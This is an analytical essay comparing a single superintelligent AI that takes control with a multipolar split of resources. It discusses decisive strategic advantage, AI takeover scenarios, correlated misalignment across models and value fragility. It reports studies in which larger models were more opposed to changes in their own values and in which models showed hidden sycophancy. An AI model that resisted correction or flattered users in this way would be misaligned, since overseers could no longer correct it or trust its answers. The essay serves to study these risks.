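# Shares for many value systems or one goal for everything: multipolar compromise compared with a singleton superintelligence

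## Singletons, multipolar settlements and shares of resources

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Such systems, if built, may come to decide what happens to the matter and energy of Earth, and later of space. Writers on the subject have mostly imagined two outcomes. In one, a single AI takes control and directs everything toward its own goal. In the other, many AIs, and perhaps human groups, each control a part and use it according to their own values. Some argue that the divided future is safer because each set of values keeps something, whereas a single AI with the wrong goal would leave nothing for anyone else. The main reply is that a single AI could itself divide things fairly, and that those sharing control in a divided world may fight over what they have or waste it.

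Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calculates that self-copying probes traveling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. At 99 percent of light speed, they could reach about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If one AI launches the probes, it can use error-correcting code to keep its goal unchanged in every copy. One set of values would then govern all those stars for trillions of years, even in regions too far apart to exchange signals. If a hundred holders instead split the 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars equally, each would get 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, hundreds of thousands of times the number in the Milky Way, and a holder with terrible values would ruin one percent of the total.

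### The terms

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly AI that no other entity could thwart would all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom's later book emphasizes the ability to solve all major global coordination problems, which are cases where separate parties would gain from acting together but cannot rely on one another to do it. On that account, a strong set of global norms, such as a binding treaty, is also a singleton if it is effectively enforced.

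An agent could become a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. He loosely compares this to the position of the United States between 1945, when it built the first atomic bombs, and 1949, when the Soviet Union had its own. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favored launching or threatening a first strike while the monopoly lasted. In 1946 the US government tried a milder course, the Baruch plan, which Stalin rejected. Under the plan, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the great powers would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters.

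The bomb probably conferred less power than the parallel suggests. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one reader thought that a quick follow-up to the first few bombs could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the ruin of a few more cities would not have defeated it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require much more than destruction does, and that what would have sufficed to rule the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

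With AI, a lead could become decisive through timing alone. In one of Bostrom's scenarios an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project that starts six months ahead then finishes three months before its rival even gets to the point of rapid self-improvement. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, reduce the matter to an inequality. The first AI ends up alone if

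attack time < lag time + defense time,

where lag time is the head start. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 20, a head start of 15 days is enough for the leader to win, and a head start of 5 days is not. The model is crude (it has two AIs, one round and no bargaining), but it does show how a small lead can matter when attack and defense take about equally long.

An actor with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. Bostrom notes that a state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion, and that human conspirators have to worry about a smaller group among them seizing power next. An AI might have neither restraint, because it might value resources without diminishing returns and, if it is a single unified agent, would have no fellow conspirators.

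A multipolar outcome is a future in which several agents with comparable power and different goals shape events, and none can overrule all the rest. Bostrom compares it, unflatteringly, to seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities that seek the protection of whichever coalition is winning. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, uses a looser definition, which requires only that no single agent takes over the world. That definition is too loose for the argument about shares, since a world without a single ruler can still leave most values with no share of resources. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on decentralized paths to advanced AI, describes a spectrum from one global authority over one AI system, through a handful of governments with nationalized projects, to a network of many AIs, people and institutions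 under shared rules.

For years, theorists spent more time on the singleton end of that spectrum, but some now think a singleton is less likely than they had assumed. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a stable spread of power among many AIs is more probable, because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware takes time to scale and competitors stay close together. Millidge also points out that, in the singleton picture, developers would have to get the AI's goals exactly right on the first attempt.

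A value system is a set of goals or moral views by which a person, group or AI ranks outcomes. Examples are classical utilitarianism, a religious tradition's view of the good life, and the bare goal of computing as many digits of pi as possible. A resource share is the fraction of all usable matter, energy and space that one value system controls, such as the one percent in the example of the hundred holders. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and the goals that the people concerned want it to pursue. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and that a goal like computing pi would be easier to program than one like human flourishing. A highly intelligent AI with the pi goal is therefore quite conceivable, and it would be misaligned with everybody. Misalignment can also be partial, as when an AI faithfully serves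 a dictator but not the dictator's subjects.

### How many agents, and how many value systems

Whether the future is a singleton or multipolar is a separate question from whether it reflects one set of values or many, though people often treat them as the same. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper on whether AI developers should share their work, Bostrom observes that a singleton is consistent with many human wills shaping the future together and also with a narrow group capturing it. Someone could therefore oppose that capture and still want a singleton. Together, the two questions give four possible cases.

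| | One value system served | Many value systems served |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent holds power** | An AI turns every reachable star into machinery for computing pi | A world authority assigns each tradition its own galaxies and keeps the peace |
| **Many agents hold power** | A billion copies of the pi-computing AI settle a billion star systems | A hundred AIs with different goals each rule their own region |

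When most people hear the word singleton, they fear the lone AI with the pi goal. Bostrom's 2005 note describes the danger with the phrase "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, and their example may inspire reform. A bad singleton has no other states outside it to do any of this. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single center of control is an irresistible target for attack or extortion and could lock in values that much of humanity opposes.

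The world authority is also one agent, but it serves many value systems. Bostrom's note explicitly allows for such an authority. On its account, a singleton can contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and may do little beyond guaranteeing their security. How to create such a singleton is a hard problem, which belongs with the reply that a single system could carry out the compromise.

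A larger number of agents does not necessarily bring a wider range of values. Bostrom takes from Carl Shulman the idea of a superorganism, a group of emulations (software copies of human minds) whose members will sacrifice themselves for the good of the whole, and extends it to any group of digital agents fully committed to one goal. Other value systems would gain nothing from there being a billion such agents. The 2005 note counts a world as a singleton if its members have all come to hold the same basic values, on the ground that the values and their holders together make up one agency in a broad sense.

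The remaining case, a hundred AIs with different goals, is the one defenders of division have in mind. It is less distinct from the world authority than the table suggests. Suppose the hundred AIs sign a treaty dividing the stars and set up an enforcement system so strong that none of them can defy it. The world then has a single highest authority, which makes it a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but each AI still holds the same share as before. The safety of a value system depends on its share and how secure that share is, and only indirectly on the number of rulers.

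### The argument from shares

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the simplest version of the argument. Suppose each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, the law of large numbers makes it likely that about a tenth of them do. The two philosophers judge the large population safer because humanity would then have advocates with real power. Even a minority could have influence, as small states do when they join coalitions.

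Assume that all the AIs are equally powerful and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of holding human values. With a single winner, humanity's average share of all resources is 0.1 × 100 percent plus 0.9 × 0, or 10 percent. With fifty surviving AIs, the average share is also 10 percent, but the risk of getting nothing falls from 90 percent to 0.9<sup>50</sup>, about half of one percent. Division therefore does not give human values more on average, but it makes getting some share nearly certain. The argument for division depends on how strong the case is for preferring that near-certainty to a gamble on everything.

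The calculation also treats each AI as an independent draw. But according to Bostrom's 2017 paper, AIs built from the same template, or from slight modifications of it, might all contain the same flaw. If fifty AIs are near-copies of one design, they are all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance of getting nothing rises back toward 90 percent. I think this is the weakest point in the thought experiment, though it is an objection to copying AIs, not to dividing resources among them.

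Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. A singleton puts all resources behind one goal, and nobody can be confident that it will be the right one. Value systems that the goal leaves out get nothing, or close to it.
2. In a multipolar outcome, each value system with a powerful enough holder keeps a share, and human values are among those that do.
3. A secure share is worth more than an equivalent chance at everything, and holders can make their shares worth still more by trading and bargaining.
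4. Threats, war and competition among the holders destroy less than the division secures.

If all four steps hold, a multipolar outcome is safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this conclusion only tentatively, and their main worry is about step 4. Humans could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs, and they concede that if such wars were likely enough, a single gamble on one AI might be better.

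Step 3 comes first because the rest of the argument depends on how value varies with the size of a share. The sections on moral trade and on bargaining among AIs cover the second half of step 3, and the section on threats, conflict and competition covers step 4. Step 2 claims that the division lasts and that humans are part of it, and the question of whether a division would endure covers both claims. Bostrom's 2017 paper gives a discouraging precedent for the second claim, since competition among many modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

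Step 1 faces two challenges. The first is over how much is lost when a singleton's goal is only slightly wrong, which is the question of value fragility. The second is that a singleton might serve many value systems at once. If people could reliably build such a singleton, a value system could keep its share without a divided world.

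## Why a guaranteed share can be worth more than a chance at everything

In a thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a single AI that has a ten percent chance of being aligned with humanity with a large population of AIs of which about a tenth are aligned. In both worlds every AI seeks power, plans strategically and keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent. They think humanity would probably do better with the large population, provided that the aligned AIs amount to a "critical mass."

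They circulated the paper as a draft for comments, and it does not seem to have been published in a journal. As of June 2026, PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, did not list it among Goldstein's publications. The pair wrote it for a Center for AI Safety fellowship, and the center's profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists no journal for it, though it does list one for another of their joint papers.

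If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, whether humanity is better off depends on how much a tenth is worth.

### Three ways value can depend on resources

To isolate that premise, suppose that each AI controls an equal share of resources, that aligned AIs use theirs exactly as humans would wish, and that the AIs neither fight nor trade. Let v(s) be the value of a share s, with v(0) = 0 for nothing and v(1) = 1 for everything. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, defines such values through gambles. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of human extinction. These values already include any dislike of risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that dislike, to differing degrees, in all twelve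 models tested on an investment task.

With one AI in charge, the expected value is 0.1 × v(1) + 0.9 × v(0), which equals 0.1 whatever the shape of v. With a large population of AIs, the expected value is v(0.1). Division is therefore better exactly when v(0.1) exceeds 0.1.

With linear values, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, and needs the same resources for each one, has values like this. Satiable values can be almost fully satisfied with a small amount of resources. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life, the same for everybody else, and an unspoiled Earth would probably be content with far less than 1 percent of the reachable stars. For the calculation, let 1 percent be enough, so that v rises linearly to 1 at s = 0.01 and stays there. Other values, such as the wish for one's own creed to prevail in most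 of the universe, are not satisfied at all until their holders control more than half of all resources.

| Kind of value | One AI takes everything | Many AIs with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Satiable, with 1 percent enough | 0.1 | 1 |
| Worth nothing below half | 0.1 | 0 |

For values that are linear in resources, dividing resources among several AIs is in itself no better or worse than leaving them all to a single AI. Any resources the AIs waste on rivalry make the single AI the better outcome, while gains from exchange would favor division.

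For someone with satiable values, the divided world is worth ten times as much as the gamble. The two would be equally good if the AIs destroyed 99 percent of all resources, because the aligned tenth would still have a thousandth of the original total, which is worth 0.1. Less extreme cases fall in between. If v is the square root of s, a guaranteed tenth is worth about 0.32, and the division is better than the gamble unless the AIs destroy at least 90 percent of resources.

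Anyone whose values need a majority should prefer the gamble. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own argument also involves a threshold, because it relies on a critical mass of aligned AIs. Suppose humanity survives if at least 5 percent of the AIs are aligned. A large population with a tenth aligned almost certainly contains enough of them. If survival takes 20 percent, the same population almost certainly falls short, and a single AI with a one in ten chance of being aligned is the better bet. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's point about coalitions is important here, since allies among the unaligned AIs would lower the number of aligned AIs that humanity needs.

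### How many AIs it takes

The figures for the divided world assume a very large number of AIs. With only N AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9<sup>N</sup>, while the expected share stays at 10 percent.

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Expected aligned share | Chance that more than half are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% | 2.8% |
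| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.015% |
| 22 | 90% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 44 | 99% | 10% | practically 0 |

With a hundred AIs or fewer, a single aligned one controls at least 1 percent of resources, and the three columns of percentages are also the expected values for the satiable, linear and majority cases. Most of the benefit to satiable values comes from the first few dozen AIs. Going from one AI to ten raises their prospects from 10 to 65 percent, while going from 44 to a thousand adds less than one percentage point.

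The steady 10 percent in the middle column is an average over widely varying outcomes. With ten AIs, humanity gets nothing about 35 percent of the time, exactly one tenth about 39 percent of the time, and more than one tenth the remaining 26 percent of the time.

The value of dividing the world among many AIs also depends on the chance that each one is aligned. If that chance is 1 percent, a large population gives satiable values a share of about 1 percent, which is just enough to satisfy them, while the gamble on a single AI is worth only 0.01. If it is 90 percent, the divided world is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9. Division helps satiable values most when alignment is unlikely, though the advantage never exceeds a factor of one hundred in this example. For values that need a majority, division is better than the gamble only when alignment is more likely than not. With a 60 percent chance per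 AI, a large population almost certainly has an aligned majority, while a single AI has a 40 percent chance of being misaligned.

The assumption of equal shares may be too generous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax," in which the extra constraints on an aligned system leave it somewhat less capable than its rivals. Suppose the tax is severe and each aligned AI ends up with a tenth of what an unaligned one controls. The aligned tenth of the population then has about 1.1 percent of all resources. Satiable values are still fully satisfied, and the outcome's worth under linear values drops to 0.011. But the same handicap would make an aligned AI less likely to win a race to become the only one. If it cuts those odds in the same proportion, the gamble is also worth 0.011, and the two options are again tied under linear values.

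### When the AIs share a flaw

Like copies of one AI, separately designed AIs could amount to a single draw if they inherit the same flaw from shared training data or a shared training method.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all the AIs stand or fall together, and otherwise they are independent. The satiable case drops from 1 to

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

A 90 percent chance of a common fate cuts the value of division to 0.19 for people who would be satisfied with a small share, the group division was supposed to help. Linear values stay at 0.1 because the expected share does not change. Values that need a majority share gain a little, rising from 0 to 0.05 when the chance of a common fate is 50 percent.

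Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has a similar effect, though a weaker one than it might seem. Suppose each AI's true chance of being aligned is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, so the average is still 10 percent. A large population then gives humanity either 1 percent or 19 percent of all resources, and both are enough for satiable values. If the two possibilities are instead 0.1 percent and 19.9 percent, the average is the same, but in the bad case satiable values reach only a tenth of their maximum, and the overall figure is again 0.55. The chance that almost no AI is aligned therefore damages the argument, while ordinary doubt about the exact rate does little harm.

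An obvious remedy is to make the AIs different from one another, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this may make them harder to align, because one method will no longer work on all of them. How much this matters depends on the values at stake. Suppose developers can either build ten different AIs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, or apply one method to all ten that either works on all of them or on none. For linear values, the common method is better if its chance of success exceeds 10 percent. For satiable values, it needs a 65 percent chance to match the ten separate attempts.

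### How alike current models are

Nobody can measure the goals of superintelligent systems, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the preferences of language models from competing developers. These studies are the closest thing to evidence on whether the draws would be independent.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 models using short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers used its choices to fit a utility score to every outcome. More capable models had more similar scores. The researchers suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. If much stronger systems had the same tendency, it would be a shared flaw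 that made any other mistake in their goals harder to correct.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma was turned into a multiple-choice question whose answers expressed different values, such as security or benevolence. How often the models chose each value correlated between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 American participants, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

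Part of that contrast comes from the study's design. Each person answered about 110 questions, while nearly every model answered 15,000 in five wordings, so chance alone would make the human results vary far more. The models' average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the human participants' average choices. If the models resemble one another because they all resemble the average person, their correlation is fairly benign, and they might well all succeed together.

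Larger samples also find that models resemble one another, but suggest that they resemble people less closely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The models clustered at the edge of the human range, in a narrower band than any human population. Most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) similarly reports that the default answers of 21 models mostly favored secular and self-expressive values in nearly every language tested, while people within each country disagreed widely.

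Models look less alike when researchers force them into hard choices. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on over 300,000 generated requests in which two legitimate values conflict, such as a request for a punchy statement without caveats telling a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Gemini models tended to favor emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models tended to favor efficiency. Because the team designed the requests to provoke disagreement, little can be inferred from these proportions about ordinary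 use, but the results show that developers shape their systems in distinct ways.

Goldstein has since studied this question directly in *AI Revealed Preferences*, written with Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026). Twenty models from ten providers had to choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose, which tests more than stated opinion. When they chose between types of question, such as explaining a concept or giving relationship advice, the median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79. When they chose between professional tasks from different industries, it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models were close to zero. When the models could write whatever they liked, they produced very similar essays, 84 percent of them contemplative in tone. When they had tools and free time, their activities differed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical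 patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

In that experiment, all twenty models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of truth, which training may have concealed. Ten companies seem to have given their models the same flaw unintentionally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

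According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's broad ranking of outcomes mostly stays the same when its deployment setting changes, but the measured rates at which it trades one outcome against another can shift by large factors. The shifts are concentrated in judgments about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, which matter most for alignment.

These studies make full independence hard to believe, but they do not establish the probability of a common fate, which the calculation needs. Agreement on everyday dilemmas is also a weak guide to what a system would do with a galaxy. Two models could agree on nearly every Reddit question and still differ on whether to obey a shutdown order. The 50% probability in the worked example is a placeholder, though it is easier to defend than zero.

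### Whether human values are satiable

Dividing resources among value systems is worth the most if human values are satiable, meaning that limited resources can fully satisfy them, as they appear to be at first sight. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live as they please, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. This future fits inside the solar system. On Bostrom's lower estimate of the number of reachable stars, one percent of them would have room for it sixty quadrillion times over.

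If an ideal civilization filled the Milky Way and went no further, someone with linear values would have to call that future a near-total failure. Forethought puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so the civilization would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. To the same person, a 0.001 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be worth about 200,000 times as much. Forethought concedes that this can seem fanatical, and most people would surely refuse the gamble.

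Even so, Forethought argues that very few moral views are satiable once people work them out in detail. It divides them into unbounded views, which set no limit on how good the world can be, and bounded views, which set a ceiling. Among unbounded views, it concentrates on linear ones. Views on which value grows faster than resources imply that it is worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. Unbounded views on which value grows more slowly than resources have, according to Forethought, most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. Whether a bounded view is satiable depends on what the ceiling covers and how the view counts bad things.

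| Where the ceiling lies | How value behaves at the scale of shares | A sure tenth against a 10 percent chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (linear) | Linear | Tie |
| Over the value of the whole universe | Almost linear | Almost a tie |
| Over what humanity adds, very high up | Almost linear | Almost a tie |
| Over what humanity adds, low down, for goods minus bads | Satiable | The sure tenth is up to ten times better |
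| Over what humanity adds, low down, for goods and bads separately | Satiable for goods, very sensitive to bads | Depends on the other holders |

If the ceiling on value applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, then everything humanity does changes the total by only a tiny amount. Over such a small range, any smooth value curve is almost straight. So even someone who believes in a ceiling would value each additional star within humanity's reach about as much as the last.

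Values are satiable only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to come near it. Forethought finds such views awkward because they can rank one option above another even when the second has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness. If they subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling, they are also too sensitive to small changes. For example, a future in which a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel many more galaxies of happiness would count as no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it count as mostly great.

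The alternative is to cap goods and bads separately and then add the two. Suppose one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and one solar system of misery gets equally far toward the lower one. Then a single miserable system is enough to spoil the future, even if it is the only one among the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars Forethought counts within reach.

A guaranteed share is of doubtful value to people who hold such a view, because others will control the remaining ninety percent. Let q be the chance that an unaligned AI fills its region with things this view counts as bad. In a large population of AIs with independent goals, at least one almost certainly will, so the bads reach their limit and cancel the goods, and the divided future is worth 1 − 1 = 0. A single AI has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × q, so these people should prefer that gamble if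 q is below one in nine. If the bads have no limit and each additional star of misery counts equally, the expected misery is the same in both futures, and division is better because it guarantees the goods.

Great wealth could also change what people want. Forethought compares the search for a nearly ideal future to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to want more after getting what one wanted. People who reached a common-sense utopia might see as much room for improvement as before. This is a good reason to doubt that one solar system, or one galaxy, would be enough forever. It is a weaker reason to call human values linear, because the amount people need to be content can rise a long way and still stop somewhere. If people needed 10 percent of all resources to be satisfied instead of 1 percent, a guaranteed tenth would still be worth 1. If they needed half, the tenth would be worth 0.2,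 twice as much as the gamble. The advantage disappears completely only if people's wants grow in step with resources until they include everything in the reachable universe.

People may also be unsure which kind of values they ought to have. Someone who gives equal weight to a linear and a satiable view, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, should value the guaranteed tenth at (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 and the gamble at 0.1. Forethought rightly warns that the common scale is arbitrary, and it thinks the most plausible ways of comparing the two kinds of view give the linear one larger stakes. In a pure division, the guaranteed tenth is still better as long as the satiable view gets some weight, because the two options are equally good on the linear view.

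That changes if rivalry among the AIs destroys a fifth of all resources. On the linear view, the gamble is then better by 0.02, while on the satiable view the share is still better by 0.9. The linear view would need stakes more than 45 times as large to outweigh the satiable view, and on some comparisons its stakes are far larger than that. If the two views agree about the worth of one happy solar system, the linear view has billions of times more at stake across the reachable universe, and even a trivial loss would favor a single AI. So for someone who takes linear values seriously, the argument for division has to come from trade or from confidence that the AIs will waste very little. For most people as they are now, who want good lives in a good world and would refuse the 0.001 percent gamble, a secure share is worth much more than a one-in-ten chance at everything.

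The same curves apply to the AIs, and they help determine whether the AIs would want to keep to a division. If losing a war means losing everything, an AI with linear values and a tenth of all resources gains, on average, from any war it has more than a 10 percent chance of winning outright. An AI that is content with 1 percent would refuse the same war even at 90 percent odds. This is one reason why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AIs with bounded utility functions. There is faint evidence that current models lean in that direction. When Mazeika and colleagues asked them about varying quantities of a good, such as numbers of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well, which means that each doubling added about the same amount of value. If such a curve held from one star to 10<sup>20</sup>, a tenth of the stars would be worth about 95 percent as much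 as all of them. But that is an enormous extrapolation from questions about much smaller quantities. Developers who wanted AIs to be content with a share would have to train for it deliberately.

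## Value fragility and whose values need a share

The calculations so far have treated each AI as either fully aligned or of no use to humans. Many AIs would probably fall in between, with goals that match human ones in most respects. If a region run by such an AI is worth nearly as much as one run by humans, it matters little who holds the shares. Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized hard for slightly different values is worth little by one's own. If that claim is true, such a region could be worth almost nothing, and shares would need to go to holders with exactly the right values.

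### Where the claim comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the classic statement of value fragility in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines minds that have every human value but one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has found love or made a discovery when it has done neither. A third cares about everything except subjective experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He thinks any one of these omissions would ruin the future, though some others would not. He would happily accept a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks it will exist only if minds whose values descend from human ones aim for it.

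In these examples a value is missing entirely, which is a special kind of small difference. Yudkowsky sometimes makes a stronger claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes him as holding that randomly altering an exact definition of worthwhile happiness makes the value of the resulting future drop rapidly.

Later in 2024, Carlsmith stated the claim more exactly. If two agents, A and B, have slightly different values on reflection, then by default a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value by B's. An agent's values on reflection are the ones it would endorse after thinking its views through and removing inconsistencies. Carlsmith admits that this notion has serious problems.

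Carlsmith separates fragility from what he calls extremely non-convergent reflection, the claim that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still differ, at least somewhat, after reflecting. Either claim could be true without the other. People might all arrive at the same values however fragile those values are, or they might arrive at different values and still like one another's ideal worlds. If both claims are true, most people would find most other people's ideal futures nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts this. He expects slightly different versions of the same person to end up with the same values, and he would not be surprised if the futures other humans would choose on reflection turned out to be pretty great by his own standards.

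Some pairs of goals are not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a universe full of them, although an agent that wants as many as possible would be very dissatisfied with just one. Paperclips do not suffer, so people who care mainly about preventing suffering would also have little to fear from a universe full of them.

### Why hard optimization separates similar goals

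Goodhart's law is the observation, from economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The relevant variant here is "extremal Goodhart." According to Carlsmith, two goals can agree closely over the familiar range of situations, but nothing ensures that they agree over the vastly larger range a powerful optimizer searches. The world that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal may then be no better, by the right goal, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to most people. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines share a track across the middle of the San Francisco area, so it hardly matters which one a passenger takes until the lines split and end on opposite sides of the map.

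The argument needs the two goals to disagree badly somewhere. Suppose u is the human goal, v is the AI's, and they never differ by more than ε on any possible world. Let h be the best world by u and a the best world by v. Then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(h) − ε ≥ u(h) − 2ε,

so the AI's favorite world is at most 2ε worse than the best one. An AI whose goal is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore harmless. The danger is an AI whose goal is right almost everywhere and wildly wrong in a few places, because a strong optimizer will find those places. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a summary by one of the researchers behind a 2026 paper on the subject, accepts that a guarantee of closeness everywhere would rule out the worst outcomes. It also doubts that anyone could check such a guarantee, since a change to the goal in one tiny region is enough to break it.

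Whether hard optimization hurts therefore depends on how the gap between the goals behaves at the extremes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal as the measure plus a discrepancy and examines the expected true goal as the measure keeps rising. That expected value falls to its minimum in the "strong" case and rises to its maximum when there is no Goodhart effect.

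It is also uncertain how hard future AIs would optimize. Carlsmith points out that the paperclip example makes value fragility look more obvious than it is, since even a paperclip-maker that optimizes weakly produces little that humans want. The case is less clear for an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean, because it might behave just as people hope in a limited range of situations.

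### Ten goods and one omission

A small model shows how much depends on how different goods combine. The model has ten goods, such as friendship, beauty and knowledge, and a budget of 1 to spend on them. Humans care about all ten equally, so they would spend 0.1 on each. An AI has the same values except that it ignores one good, so it spends a ninth of the budget on each of the other nine.

If the value of the outcome is the geometric mean of the ten amounts, it is zero, because one amount is zero. If value is the sum of their square roots, the human allocation is worth 10 × √0.1, or about 3.16, and the AI's is worth 9 × √(1/9) = 3, which preserves about 95 percent of the value. By the same measure, an AI that ignored five of the ten goods would still preserve 71 percent.

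The difference between total loss and a 5 percent loss depends on how the goods combine and on the neglected good getting exactly nothing. The table gives the fraction of the best possible value that remains when the neglected good gets a small part of the budget and the other nine share the rest equally. The last column uses the plain product of the ten amounts.

| Part of the budget for the neglected good | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean | Product |
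|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| One millionth | 95% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 percent | 96% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 1 percent | 98% | 87% | 24% |
| 10 percent (the human choice) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the geometric mean, giving a good only a thousandth of the budget still preserves more than two thirds of the value. The AI might not even have to want the good for some of it to exist. One comment on *On the fragility of values*, a post that disputes part of Yudkowsky's claim, notes that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide though nobody is trying to maximize it. But some of Yudkowsky's examples, such as consciousness, are hard to supply in small amounts, and a world where nobody is conscious has none at all.

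Forethought favors the view that value is very fragile. In its toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while the best feasible future, which is better than 99.9% of the others, is worth 0.48. A world of happy, free clones may therefore lose most of its value just because it lacks diversity.

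In the model, a future can score well on average across the five factors and still be poor, but the low numbers depend on value being the plain product of those factors. If value were their geometric mean, the average future would be worth (5/6)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.40. Forethought's model also assumes that nobody steers the future, whereas an AI with nearly human values would raise most of the factors.

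### Theorems about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general results about goods omitted from an AI's goal. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot keeps optimizing the world for a goal that includes only some of the attributes.

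If the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could lower it a little, spend the saved resources on an attribute its goal includes, and do better by that goal, so the process would not yet have settled.

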